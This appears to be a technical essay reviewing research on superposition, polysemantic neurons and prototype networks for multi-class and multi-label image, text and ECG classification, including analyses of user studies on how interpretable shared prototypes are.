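The smallest case has two features and a single number to store them in. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or store one as positive values and the other as negative values. If only the positive feature is active, at 0.8, the two readouts are 0.8 and −0.8. ReLU turns the −0.8 into zero, and both outputs are right. Sharing the number this way fails when both features are active, because they partly or fully cancel. If each is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the other, dropping a feature causes errors on 10% of inputs and sharing causes errors on 1%. Sharing therefore causes fewer errors when features are sparse,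 while a feature's importance affects whether the network gives it its own dimension or drops it.

To see what happens to individual neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the middle layer. They used ten features and five neurons, and made each feature three-quarters as important as the one before it. For each sparsity level shown here, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss:

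| How often each feature is active | Neurons with one feature | Neurons with several | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of inputs or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

As the features become rarer, neurons change from monosemantic (one feature each) to polysemantic, starting with those that represent less important features. In the last row, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs.

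"Toy Models of Superposition" also tested features that occur together, by training a network to store three pairs in two dimensions. When the features were active on less than about 5% of inputs, the network stored all six, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more common, the pairs collapsed one after another into single directions, each of which kept the sum of its two features and lost the difference between them. When there were enough dimensions, though, features that occurred together got orthogonal directions. In this model, then, features are bundled only if they occur together and dimensions are scarce. Co-occurrence isn't enough by itself because the two features in a pair, although always active together, take independent values, so the loss still distinguishes them. Labels that agree on every example don't differ even in their values.

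Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Ivanitskiy and colleagues have since proved how many features can be active at once before a ReLU readout misidentifies them. Well-spread directions in m dimensions overlap by about 1/√m. If k features are active and their overlaps with an inactive feature all have the same sign, the false signal is about k/√m, so k has to stay below roughly √m. In random combinations the overlaps mostly cancel, and k can reach about m/log n, where n is the total number of features. With 1,024 neurons and 10,000 features, the limits are about 32 active features in the worst case and 110 in the random case, ignoring constants.

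Label scores come from a linear readout, with no ReLU to remove noise from the result. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 theorem by Garg and colleagues for this case. The width needed for accurate readout grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. A layer can therefore hold many rare features with little extra width, but needs much more width if many are active together. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Prieto and colleagues in which overlap between correlated features helps to reconstruct both, so overlap is not always harmful. These results concern which arrangements can work or minimise a simplified loss, and a real network may learn a different arrangement.

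### Sharing with room to spare

If a shortage of neurons were the only cause, a sufficiently wide network would keep its labels apart. One reason to doubt this is weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights that developers commonly add to the loss. Halving a ReLU unit's incoming weights and doubling its readout weights leaves the outputs unchanged, so the penalty is lowest when the two sides balance. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, show that for a network with one hidden layer the penalty then amounts to

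Σ_k √(Σ_t w_tk²)

with each unit's incoming weights rescaled to length one. Suppose A and B need the same evidence, with readout weights of 3 and 4. Two copies of the unit cost 3 + 4 = 7, and one shared unit costs √(9 + 16) = 5. For 14 labels that each need a weight of 1, separate copies cost 14 and a shared unit costs 3.7. The square root makes the difference. If the penalty added up the absolute values of the readout weights instead, A and B would cost 7 either way. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023) derives a penalty of the same type, known as the group lasso, for a simpler linear network.

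Networks can share units across labels even when the labels are unrelated and the network has more neurons than it needs. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak, 2024) shows this for networks with a single number as input and several outputs, one per task. Each neuron puts a bend in the output curves at some input value. With one task, many different curves can fit the training points and minimise the training objective equally well. With two or more tasks, the best solution is almost always unique. It joins neighbouring training points with straight lines, so every bend falls at a training point, and all the tasks use the same set of neurons. The proof covers only one-dimensional inputs, and the results for higher dimensions are approximate. A bend in a curve is also very different from a concept that a person could name.

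Sharing can also arise by chance. Before training, each feature correlates best with some neuron, and if a penalty favours having few active neurons, that neuron tends to end up representing the feature. Two given features have the same best neuron with probability 1/m, so n features produce about n²/2m such collisions. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, that is about eight collisions, even with 16 neurons per feature. In about half of the collisions, the two features start with opposite signs. A ReLU readout can then tell them apart, as in the two-feature example above, so training does not push them onto separate neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* calls the result incidental polysemanticity and identifies noise in the neurons as another possible cause. The overlap is harmless only if the two features rarely appear together, as most unrelated pairs probably do, because otherwise they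 cancel and the loss rises.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, give a clear example of a network that shares neurons even though it has more than it needs. They trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output on a formula of eight clauses. Each clause is true when both of its inputs are on, and the network should output "true" when at least one clause is true. Eight neurons would have been enough, one for each clause, but the trained network spread each clause over several neurons and used the same neurons for different clauses. It used neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15 for the clause joining inputs 3 and 11, and neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14 for the clause joining inputs 9 and 13. Neuron 4 served four clauses.

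The network still works because any two clauses share only some of their neurons. When inputs 3 and 11 are on, six neurons respond strongly. When inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different clauses, are on, only neurons 0 and 4 respond strongly, and another neuron with a negative readout weight offsets their contributions. Someone who looked at neuron 4 alone could not tell the two cases apart, although the correct answer is "true" in the first and "false" in the second.

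Adler and colleagues hypothesize that training finds overlapping codes because they far outnumber codes that give each clause its own neuron. With eight clauses and 16 neurons, there are about 5 × 10⁸ ways to give each clause its own neuron and about 10²⁹ ways to give each clause any five neurons, though many of the latter would overlap too much to work. The number of solutions also matters less than how many random starting points lead to each kind, which nobody has counted. Their example has a single output, so the network never has to identify which clause was true. With a separate label for each clause, overlaps would probably do more harm.

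Other networks do develop specialised neurons. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary networks with 4,096 neurons on data from 25 clusters. Each cluster had its own rule for computing the answer, and the networks received no cluster labels. Depending on the activation function, 16% to 78% of the active neurons had incoming weights aligned with a single cluster. Of these neurons, 46% to 96% had more than half of their activity come from their cluster. Randomly oriented weights gave essentially no specialisation.

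Multiplying the two shares for each activation function shows that about 10% of active neurons were specialised in both senses with ReLU, and about 42% with ReGLU, a gated variant. Even with ReGLU, more than half of the active neurons were not specialised in both senses. The data also favoured specialisation, because every input belonged to exactly one cluster and the network never had to apply two rules at once, as it may with multi-label data. The experiment differs from the one with eight clauses in its size, data and task, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters.

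### What a designer can change

The most direct way to separate the concepts is to change the training data. In the example with 100 photographs, the developer could count each of the 10 disagreements nine times, so that they weigh as much as the 90 agreements. A merged unit would then leave half of the loss instead of a tenth. This only works if the labels sometimes disagree. If developers marked a request "harmful" exactly when they wanted the model to refuse it, no reweighting could separate harmfulness from refusal. They would need new examples, such as harmless requests that the model should refuse for some other reason, or new labels that depend on only one of the concepts. Under strict conditions, training on many varied tasks provably separates the underlying concepts.

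Widening the network relieves the shortage of dimensions, and doubling the number of neurons halves the expected number of chance collisions. But a shared unit still incurs a smaller weight decay penalty than separate units would. To counter that advantage, a designer has to change the penalty, for example by penalizing each nonzero readout weight, or control training more directly by blocking the gradients from chosen examples before they reach a chosen unit. The experiment with 25 clusters suggests that the activation function also matters.

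Some causes of shared units remain whatever the designer does. Random starting weights still determine some of the pairings, and retraining from new weights may only replace one accidental pairing with another. If two diseases nearly always occur together, a hospital will have few X-rays showing one without the other, however many it collects. Labels also often share evidence because it is relevant to both. Every photograph of bird A or bird B can help train a shared wing-bar detector, whereas separate detectors would each learn from fewer photographs.

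## Prototypes shared between mutually exclusive classes

Prototype networks are useful for studying how sharing affects explanations because the designer decides before training whether a unit may serve one label or several. The best-known ones identify bird species or car models. Each photograph has exactly one correct label, so the networks apply softmax to their scores.

### One class per prototype

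Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) in *This Looks Like That*. They trained it on photographs of 200 bird species and gave each species ten prototypes of its own, 2,000 in all.

An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, called patches, each of which describes roughly one region. A prototype is a vector of the same length. ProtoPNet computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and every patch and converts it to a similarity:

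s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite when a patch matches the prototype exactly. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The prototype's activation is the highest of its 49 similarities, so it measures how well the best patch matches, wherever that patch is. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.95 to a prototype of its own species' head and 1.45 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow head.

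During the main stage of training, Chen and colleagues hold the readout weights of the last layer fixed. A prototype's weight is 1 for its own species and −0.5 for each of the other 199. The loss has three parts:

L = cross-entropy + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep

Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss for softmax outputs. The cluster cost, Clst, is the squared distance between a photograph's patches and the nearest prototype of its own species, averaged over the training photographs. Minimising it pulls each photograph towards at least one prototype of its own species. The separation cost, Sep, is the negative of the average squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other species, so it falls as the patches move away from those prototypes.

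Chen and colleagues then project each prototype, replacing it with the nearest patch from the training photographs of its own species, so that the picture shown to users depicts the vector the network uses. They prove that confident, correct predictions stay correct after projection if the prototypes move only a little. Finally, they retrain only the last layer, with a penalty that pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero.

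In the finished network, a prototype counts for one species and hardly at all for the others, so a user who reads "because of this wing" also learns which label the wing supported. Accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than in the same networks without prototypes.

### What separation does to a common feature

Suppose birds A and B have the same wing bar, and each species has a wing-bar prototype. In a photograph of B, A's prototype matches the wing bar well, with a similarity of 4.6. With the fixed weights, this adds 4.6 to A's score and subtracts 2.3 from B's, which multiplies the odds of A against B by about 1,000. B's wing-bar prototype can offset this if it matches equally well. But the separation cost still falls if B's wing patch moves away from A's prototype, while the cluster cost keeps the patch close to B's prototype. Both costs are low only if the network places the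 two wing bars far apart, although they look the same.

Chen and colleagues intended the separation cost and the negative weights to penalise a prototype for a concept that other species also have, because they wanted each prototype to be characteristic of one species. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) describe a prototype affected by this kind of penalty. It matches the wing of a Chipping Sparrow, but training pushes it to give a low similarity to almost the same wing on a Field Sparrow. They also found that retraining the last layer can make some of a species' weights for its own prototypes negative, so that a close match counts against the species it is supposed to support.

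Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) ran a simpler test in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*. They rendered scenes of three classes, each with three shapes. The first class had a cube, a sphere and a cone, and each of the other two classes also contained one of these shapes. Accuracy was high, but prototypes often covered parts of two shapes, such as the cube and the cone in the first class, when ideally each shape would have its own prototype. All the prototypes of one class showed background.

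Separation could explain the mixed patches, since a cone also appeared in the third class but a cube next to a cone appeared only in the first. But it can't fully explain them, because mixed patches also appeared in a second dataset whose classes shared no shapes.

### Merging prototypes after training

Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, start from a trained ProtoPNet and merge prototypes that seem to mean the same thing. Distance between the vectors is a poor guide to meaning here, because training has pushed similar prototypes of different species apart. They compare responses instead. For prototypes p and q, with activations s_p(x) and s_q(x) on photograph x, the similarity is

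1 / Σ_x (s_p(x) − s_q(x))²

summed over all training photographs. Two prototypes are similar if they respond alike to the same photographs, wherever their vectors lie.

Merging p into q means deleting p and adding its readout weights to those of q. If p counted only for bird A and q only for bird B, q now counts for both. In the experiments, each round merged 5% to 15% of the prototypes and then retrained the last layer. When Rymarczyk and colleagues retrained the prototypes too, accuracy on the bird images was two to nine percentage points lower, depending on the image network.

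They compared three ways of ending up with 400 prototypes for the 200 bird species, using an image network called ResNet-34:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ProtoPShare: train 2,000 prototypes, then merge | 74.7% |
| ProtoPNet: two prototypes per species throughout | 72.6% |
| All species share 400 prototypes from the start | 68.3% |

The order was the same with three other image networks. So for a fixed number of prototypes, merging them works better than keeping them separate, and sharing them from the start works worst. Merging does lose some accuracy, however. Chen and colleagues reported 79.2% accuracy for ProtoPNet with ResNet-34 and ten prototypes per species.

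In one merge, eighteen prototypes from seventeen species became one, and all eighteen showed a belly brighter than the wings. ProtoPNet had stored the same visual concept eighteen times, including twice for one species. Its clean-up step removes prototypes whose closest training patches come from several species, because Chen and colleagues say these mostly show background. Rymarczyk and colleagues examined the removed prototypes and judged that about 30% showed meaningful parts of the bird. The step therefore also discards markings that many species share.

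The accuracy figures are weak evidence that merged prototypes mean the same thing, because merging prototypes at random also worked "surprisingly well", even after half of them were gone. A small user study provides more direct evidence. Its 57 participants compared two pairs of prototypes at a time, one chosen by the response-based measure and one by distance between vectors, and judged which pair was more consistent. Of 285 answers, 195 favoured the response-based pair and 61 the other, with 29 undecided. This shows that the response-based measure is better than distance, but distance was easy to beat because the training was designed to make it misleading.

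Rymarczyk and colleagues write that the network that shared prototypes from the start "does not clearly explain a prediction" because it assigns every prototype to every class. Each prototype has 200 readout weights, all of which may matter, so naming the prototype doesn't rule out any of the 200 labels. This objection is much weaker for a prototype that serves two or three species, because their names fit next to the picture.

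### Learning which classes share

ProtoPShare must start from a full ProtoPNet. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, removed that requirement with ProtoPool, which learns the prototypes and their assignment to classes together. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, chose ProtoPool to represent shared prototypes in a comparison with ProtoPNet.

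ProtoPool has one pool of prototypes, 202 for the bird dataset, and gives every class ten slots. Each slot has a probability for every prototype in the pool, and its activation is the average of the prototypes' activations weighted by those probabilities. At the start every probability is about 0.005, so each slot draws on the whole pool. Training adds random noise to the assignment of prototypes to slots and gradually sharpens it until one prototype in each slot has nearly all the probability. A further loss penalizes assigning the same prototype to two slots of one class. When Rymarczyk and colleagues left the assignment soft throughout training, the prototypes usually collapsed to a single point.

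ProtoPool also differs from ProtoPNet in other ways. The readout weights start at 1 between a class and its own slots and at 0 everywhere else, with no negative weights. Projection selects the nearest patch among all the classes that use a prototype, so a picture of one species can represent a feature shared by several. The activation is the highest similarity in the photograph minus the average similarity, which the paper calls focal similarity. A prototype that matches most of the photograph slightly, as background prototypes tend to, therefore gets a low activation.

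With ResNet-34, ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy on the bird dataset with 202 prototypes. The same paper lists ProtoPNet at 79.5% with 1,655 prototypes. Sharing prototypes from the start can therefore work well if the network also learns which classes share each one.

On car models, a prototype served 2.73 classes on average, and some served more than thirty. This average seems too low for the design. If each of the 196 car models filled its ten slots with different prototypes, the 195 prototypes in the pool would have 1,960 assignments, or about ten classes each. An average of 2.73 implies fewer than three prototypes per class. Either many slots repeated a prototype or never converged to a single one, or the average counts only some of the assignments.

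In an illustration from the ProtoPool paper, the Prothonotary Warbler and the Wilson Warbler share four prototypes for yellow feathers, and each has three of its own for the head and wings. As long as the readout weights stay near 1, the yellow-feather prototypes count equally for both warblers, so the choice between them depends only on the other prototypes. Those may be less active and so appear lower in the list a user sees, or not at all.

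### Asking people

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) tested explanations on workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They trained six prototype networks, all using the ResNet-18 image network, on the birds, the cars and a set of seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. They also included ACE, a method that finds recurring image pieces but does not classify. Workers had to pass a qualification test, and every batch of questions contained checks for careless answers.

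The first experiment tested whether a prototype was clear in itself. Workers saw two prototypes from different methods and picked the one that better marked an identifying part of the subject. In a second version, they could also answer "both" or "none", which measured the share of prototypes that people found acceptable.

In the second experiment, workers saw a prototype next to the region it matched in a new photograph and judged whether the two showed the same thing. This experiment also had a forced-choice version and a version that allowed the answers "both" and "none".

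In the third experiment, workers had to guess which class the network had chosen for a photograph. They saw the photograph, the network's ten most active prototypes, the region each prototype matched and a relative confidence. Each prototype was shown with the number of its class but not the name, so that knowledge of birds or cars would not help. ProtoPool's prototypes have no single class, so Davoodi and colleagues listed the top three classes for each.

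| Method | Prototype clear | Match acceptable | Decision guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The first two columns come from the versions that allowed the answers "both" and "none", which covered 1,304 and 1,984 pairs. The forced-choice versions, which covered 1,104 and 1,156 pairs, gave broadly similar rankings. Workers picked ProtoPNet's prototypes 52% of the time and ProtoPool's 47%, and for matches, 64% and 48%. The last column is based on 607 explanations.

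The middle column shows that people rejected more than half of the matches for every method, so "this looks like that" was usually false to human viewers. But the figure later authors remember is ProtoPool's 48.8%.

### Is sharing to blame?

In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) cite a user study by Davoodi and colleagues as showing that ProtoPool's reuse of prototypes across classes "led to significantly worse interpretability" than ProtoPNet. Davoodi and colleagues attributed the result both to prototypes with several classes and to the large number of prototypes that ProtoPool needs for a decision. Their experiment can't separate the effects of these two causes or rule out others.

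Sharing did not make the prototypes themselves much harder to understand. ProtoPool trails ProtoPNet by about four points in the first column and nine in the second. ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and so also shares them among many classes, has some of the clearest prototypes. The large gap, 47 points, appears only when people have to work out a label from the prototypes.

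That step was much easier with ProtoPNet because each of the ten prototypes came with one class number. A worker could look for the number that appeared most often, with the highest confidence, without looking at the pictures. With ProtoPool, the worker had up to thirty numbers. If each of the 200 bird species has a different prototype in each of its slots, each prototype serves about ten species, and the display leaves out about seven of them. The class the network chose could therefore be missing from the lists for several of the prototypes that supported it.

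In principle, people could have worked out the network's answer from complete lists. Davoodi and colleagues kept only photographs on which the network gave the same answer from its ten most active prototypes alone, so adding up the evidence for each class should usually recover that answer. Sharing does make a complete explanation longer, which is a real drawback because few people would want to read a hundred class numbers. But the 48.8% result comes from people who were given a shortened explanation.

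The same filter makes ProtoPool's sample unusual. On the bird test set, only 12% of its decisions stayed the same with ten prototypes, and only 39% did with 100 of its 202 prototypes. At the 12% rate, about 24 of the 200 bird photographs in the study would have passed the filter. The table gives one figure for all three datasets, so the animal set may strongly affect it. On that set, ProtoPool had twelve prototypes for seven classes. If each class kept ten slots and filled them with different prototypes, any two classes shared at least eight, and a worker could have learned almost nothing from the class numbers.

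Davoodi and colleagues wanted at least 70% accuracy from every network on the cars, but ProtoPool reached 49.5%. Its inventors reported 89.3% with the somewhat larger ResNet-34. Workers were guessing the network's answer, not the true one, so poor accuracy need not have lowered their score. The low accuracy does suggest that something went wrong in training, possibly in the assignment of prototypes to classes. In the inventors' tests, leaving out the noisy sharpening step cut accuracy on cars from 88.9% to 64.5%.

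ProtoPool also differs in its similarity function, which affects how people rate its explanations. In a study by ProtoPool's inventors, 40 workers rated how salient the highlighted feature was, from 1 to 5, giving 2,400 answers. ProtoPool scored 3.66 with focal similarity and 2.85 without it. Both versions share prototypes, so sharing does not explain the 0.8-point difference. Focal similarity probably helped ProtoPool in this respect, so it is unlikely to explain the low score, but its effect shows that comparing two whole systems reveals little about any one part.

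Some independent evidence supports the harsher reading. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues showed 15 people the prototypes for a class and asked them to pick the class from ten everyday ones, such as "snowmobile". Participants were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree. Again the task favours prototypes tied to one class, since a piece of a snowmobile photograph reveals the class. The first prototypes on a path through the tree are meant to split the classes into broad groups, and nobody could name a class from those. Davoodi and colleagues left ProtoTree out of their third experiment because the tree did not fit the format, and they cite an earlier study in which people could follow it.

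The claim in *ProtoSSL* is stronger than its evidence. People guessed badly when a shared prototype network was explained to them with a list of ten prototypes and three classes for each, but it is unclear whether sharing caused this. ProtoPShare would allow a much cleaner test, because merging prototypes doesn't change the image network or the similarity function. Researchers could show people explanations from the same network before and after merging, listing every class that uses each prototype. The number of prototypes would still change, and accuracy might too, but far less would differ than between ProtoPNet and ProtoPool.

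### Fewer prototypes or more specific ones

How useful sharing is depends on who reads the explanation. An auditor inspecting the whole network has 202 pictures to look at instead of 2,000, and can see which classes the network treats as alike. In ProtoPShare, for example, the Audi S5 Coupe shares four prototypes with the Audi S5 Convertible and none with an Acura sedan. ProtoPNet doesn't show these similarities, because training moves the classes' common features apart.

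ProtoPNet could make most of its decisions with ten prototypes, so a short list was usually a fair explanation of a single prediction. ProtoPool has fewer prototypes in total but needs far more of them for each decision. This is probably because its most active prototypes are often common ones that support many classes equally, while the features that distinguish those classes rank lower.

If that is right, the list should rank prototypes by how much they favour the chosen class over the runner-up, as in a contrastive explanation, rather than by activation. For the two warblers, the prototypes for yellow feathers would drop off the list and those for heads and wings would move to the top. The explanation would be specific even if the pool stayed small. None of these studies tested this ranking with people.

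Ranking does not help if a prototype has more than one meaning, and a prototype that serves thirty car models has many chances to pick up a second one. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) found such cases in a later network whose classes also share prototypes, including a prototype that combined throats and heads of different colours. They split such a prototype by copying it along with its readout weights, sorting its best-matching patches into two groups, by hand or automatically, and training each copy on one group while the rest of the network stays fixed. Each new prototype then has one meaning, though it can still serve several classes.

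## Prototypes when several labels are true at once

When a photograph shows one bird species, anything a prototype matches belongs either to that species or to the background. A chest X-ray can show several diseases, and its labels usually apply to the whole image. If an X-ray is labelled both "mass" (a large, solid-looking growth) and "edema" (fluid in the lung tissue), the labels don't indicate which patch shows which disease. ProtoPNet's losses are meant to tie each prototype to one class, but on such images they can tie it to the wrong one.

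### How a mass prototype can settle on edema

Wang and colleagues start from ProtoPNet's two losses, adapted to several labels. For an X-ray with patches f, the cluster loss is

Clst = min ‖f − p‖², over all patches f and all prototypes p in P

where P contains the prototypes of every disease on the X-ray's label list. The separation loss is

Sep = max(0, 2 − min ‖f − p‖²), over all patches f and all prototypes p outside P

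It penalises a prototype of an absent disease that comes within a squared distance of 2 of any patch.

Suppose an X-ray shows both a mass and edema. One mass prototype is at a squared distance of 0.1 from an edema patch and 3 from the mass, while the nearest edema prototype is at a squared distance of 1 from the edema patch. The cluster loss is the smallest distance between any patch and any prototype of either disease, so here it is 0.1. Training lowers it by moving the mass prototype even closer to the edema. The separation loss doesn't correct this because it covers only the prototypes of absent diseases. The classification loss doesn't correct it either, because the mass score is already high, as it should be for this X-ray.

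The error shows up only on an X-ray with edema and no mass. The same prototype is still 0.1 from an edema patch, but here it causes a separation loss of 1.9 and wrongly raises the mass score. Whether the error persists through training therefore depends on how often edema appears without a mass. Co-occurring labels merge in ordinary units for the same reason.

Projection can then hide the mistake. An X-ray that shows both mass and edema counts as a mass image, so the patch that replaces the mass prototype may well show the edema, in which case the user sees a picture of edema labeled "mass".

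This example is an illustration. The failures Wang and colleagues show come from earlier prototype networks trained on the same X-rays. In one, a mass prototype responds to both the mass and an effusion, which is fluid around the lung. In another, the prototype misses the mass altogether. These pictures are selected examples, with no count of how many prototypes go wrong.

### Training on one label at a time

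The natural remedy is to give the network evidence for one disease at a time. Wang and colleagues' method, CIPL (cross- and intra-image prototypical learning), approximates this by training on pairs of X-rays that have at least one label in common. The network divides each X-ray into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. It then rebuilds the first X-ray from the patches of the second, replacing each patch f_i with a weighted average of the second X-ray's patches g_j:

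f̃_i = Σ_j a_ij g_j

a_ij = exp(−‖f_i − g_j‖²) / Σ_m exp(−‖f_i − g_m‖²)

The most similar patches get the most weight. This step is a form of co-attention.

Suppose the first X-ray shows a mass and edema, and the second shows a mass and a nodule, which is a smaller round spot. The mass patch in the first has a close match in the second. The edema patch has none, so it becomes a blend of the most similar patches available, such as healthy lung. The rebuilt X-ray should then contain a mass but no edema, and the network trains on it with only the shared label, mass. If a mass prototype represents edema instead, it now has nothing to match, so the mass score is too low and the classification loss pushes the prototype towards the mass.

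Co-attention in effect creates the examples that the data lack, in which one disease appears without the other. It can't do this when both X-rays show both diseases, because the rebuilding then keeps both. If every mass in the training set came with edema, no pair of X-rays would separate them. The rebuilding also keeps ribs, hearts and other normal structures, since every X-ray has them.

CIPL also trains on two copies of the same X-ray, altered in contrast, rotation and other ways. One loss penalizes differences between the two copies' similarity maps, and another penalizes differences between their predictions. These losses do not address co-occurring diseases, which makes them a useful comparison.

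Wang and colleagues tested this on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 X-rays with 14 disease labels. They measured classification by AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with a disease gets a higher score for it than a random X-ray without it. To measure localisation, they averaged the similarity maps of a disease's prototypes, kept the strongest region and compared it with a radiologist's box. In the last column below, a case counted as correct if the overlap between the region and the box was more than 30% of their combined area.

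| Training losses | Mean AUC | Correct localisation |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet's losses | 0.809 | 37% |
| With co-attention between X-rays | 0.824 | 43% |
| With agreement between similarity maps | 0.814 | 44% |
| With agreement between predictions | 0.820 | 40% |
| All together | 0.828 | 47% |

The final AUC of 0.828 was the highest of the networks compared, slightly above the 0.825 of a network that also learned from radiology reports. With a looser requirement of 10% overlap, localisation rose from 68% with ProtoPNet to 78% with CIPL.

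The localisation figures are weak evidence that co-attention separates diseases. Agreement between similarity maps, which does not address co-occurrence, improved localisation slightly more than co-attention did. The average over a disease's 50 prototypes can also be in the right place even when a few of them are on another disease. A direct test would measure how often the map for one disease falls inside the box for another. But the test set has 984 boxes on 880 X-rays, so at most 104 X-rays have more than one box, and edema is not among the eight diseases with boxes.

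Better evidence comes from a set of 5,856 children's X-rays with one label each. Co-attention raised AUC only from 0.960 to 0.963 on these X-rays, but from 0.832 to 0.863 on a multi-label set of eye photographs. If co-attention helps mainly by separating labels that occur together, it should help more on the multi-label set, as it did. However, the X-rays also left less room for improvement.

In one remaining failure, CIPL's mass prototypes responded to a nodule on an X-ray, and the network wrongly predicted a mass. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because masses and nodules both have a regular, confined shape, and they plan to push the two sets of prototypes further apart. But a round spot is evidence for both labels, which differ mostly in size, so forcing the prototypes apart could repeat the problem ProtoPNet had with wing bars. CIPL also turns each disease's score into a probability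 by comparing it with the score for "no findings". Its explanations therefore address why the network predicted a mass rather than no findings, but not why it predicted a mass rather than a nodule.

Individual labels are easier to isolate in text, because a document can be cut into parts. *ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) classifies hotel reviews by the aspects they discuss. It splits a review such as "The view was breathtaking, but the staff was rude" at the comma and gives each part its own labels, with help from a language model. It assigns each part to the one prototype that part resembles most. In training, a prototype's target labels for a review are the labels of that review's parts assigned to it.

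Training also alternates between two phases. In one, the prototypes learn to form coherent, distinct groups of phrases without using labels, while the classifier stays fixed. In the other, the classifier learns which labels go with each prototype, while the prototypes stay fixed. This prevents a label such as "mass" from directly pulling a prototype towards the wrong phrase, such as one about edema.

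Splitting text at punctuation doesn't always isolate a label. "Friendly staff and spotless rooms" has no comma, so it would stay whole and carry two labels, and a prototype for such phrases would serve both. ProtoSiTex allows this because it doesn't limit a prototype to one label.

Unlike the units in a simple last layer, its prototypes have no fixed readout weights. Each prototype first draws information from all parts of the review, and three further layers then turn the result into the prototype's label scores. The same prototype can therefore support "staff" in one review and both "staff" and "check-in" in another. No single table of readout weights would cover all reviews, so an explanation would have to give the prototype's label scores for the review at hand. To show users what a prototype means, Nareti and colleagues have a language model summarise the training phrases closest to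 it, but the summary leaves out the labels the prototype supports.

### Keeping related diagnoses close

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through 12 channels, called leads. PTB-XL, a public set of 21,799 ten-second ECGs, uses 71 labels, many of which occur together. In *ProtoECGNet*, Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025) dealt with this overlap by keeping some labels fully apart and deliberately letting others stay close.

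The model's architecture separates the labels into groups. Two physicians sorted them by what a doctor must examine. Sixteen depend on rhythm over the whole recording, 52 on the shape of the signal within about a second, and three on a pattern spread across all leads for the full ten seconds. Each group has its own network, or branch, with its own prototypes, and the branches train separately. A rhythm label and a shape label therefore can't share a prototype during this stage, however often they occur together. Sethi and colleagues acknowledge that some diagnoses involve both rhythm and shape, which the sorting ignores.

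Within a branch, the cluster loss has the same weakness as before. It rewards the best match between a recording and any prototype of any label the recording has. Sethi and colleagues added a loss that acts on pairs of prototypes. With S_ij for the similarity of prototypes i and j, it is

L = −½ [Σ C_ij S_ij / Σ C_ij − Σ (1 − C_ij) S_ij / Σ (1 − C_ij)]

where each sum runs over all pairs. C_ij is the number of recordings that have both prototypes' labels, divided by the number that have at least one of them. If 45 recordings have both and 10 have only one, C_ij is 45/55, or about 0.82.

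Collecting the terms that multiply S_ij shows that the loss pulls two prototypes together when their C_ij is above the average over all pairs and pushes them apart when it is below. Most pairs of diagnoses rarely occur together, so the average is probably low, and modest co-occurrence is enough to pull two prototypes together. A further loss pushes all prototypes towards orthogonality so that they don't become copies of each other.

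The loss pulls together the prototypes of labels that occur together because related diagnoses often share a sign. Several kinds of heart attack, for example, leave abnormal Q waves, which are early dips in the heartbeat signal. This is a sensible correction to a rule that pushes every label's prototypes apart, but co-occurrence is a crude measure of shared evidence. Two diseases of old age can appear in the same patients and produce quite different signs. Conversely, left and right bundle branch block, two faults in how the electrical signal spreads, both widen the main spike of the heartbeat. Doctors seldom diagnose them together, so the loss would push their prototypes apart despite the shared sign.

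In the last stage, a single classifier uses the prototypes of all three branches to compute all 71 scores. Training penalizes the readout weights between a label and other labels' prototypes, but these weights can still be nonzero. The pairwise loss raised this classifier's mean AUC from 0.9010 to 0.9248, compared with 0.9219 for the best ordinary network in the paper, which has no prototypes.

| Setting | Without pairwise loss | With pairwise loss |
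|---|---|---|
| Rhythm branch, 16 labels | 0.8730 | 0.8758 |
| Shape branch, 52 labels | 0.9023 | 0.9056 |
| Whole-recording branch, 3 labels | 0.7461 | 0.8606 |
| All labels, each from its own branch | 0.8918 | 0.9048 |
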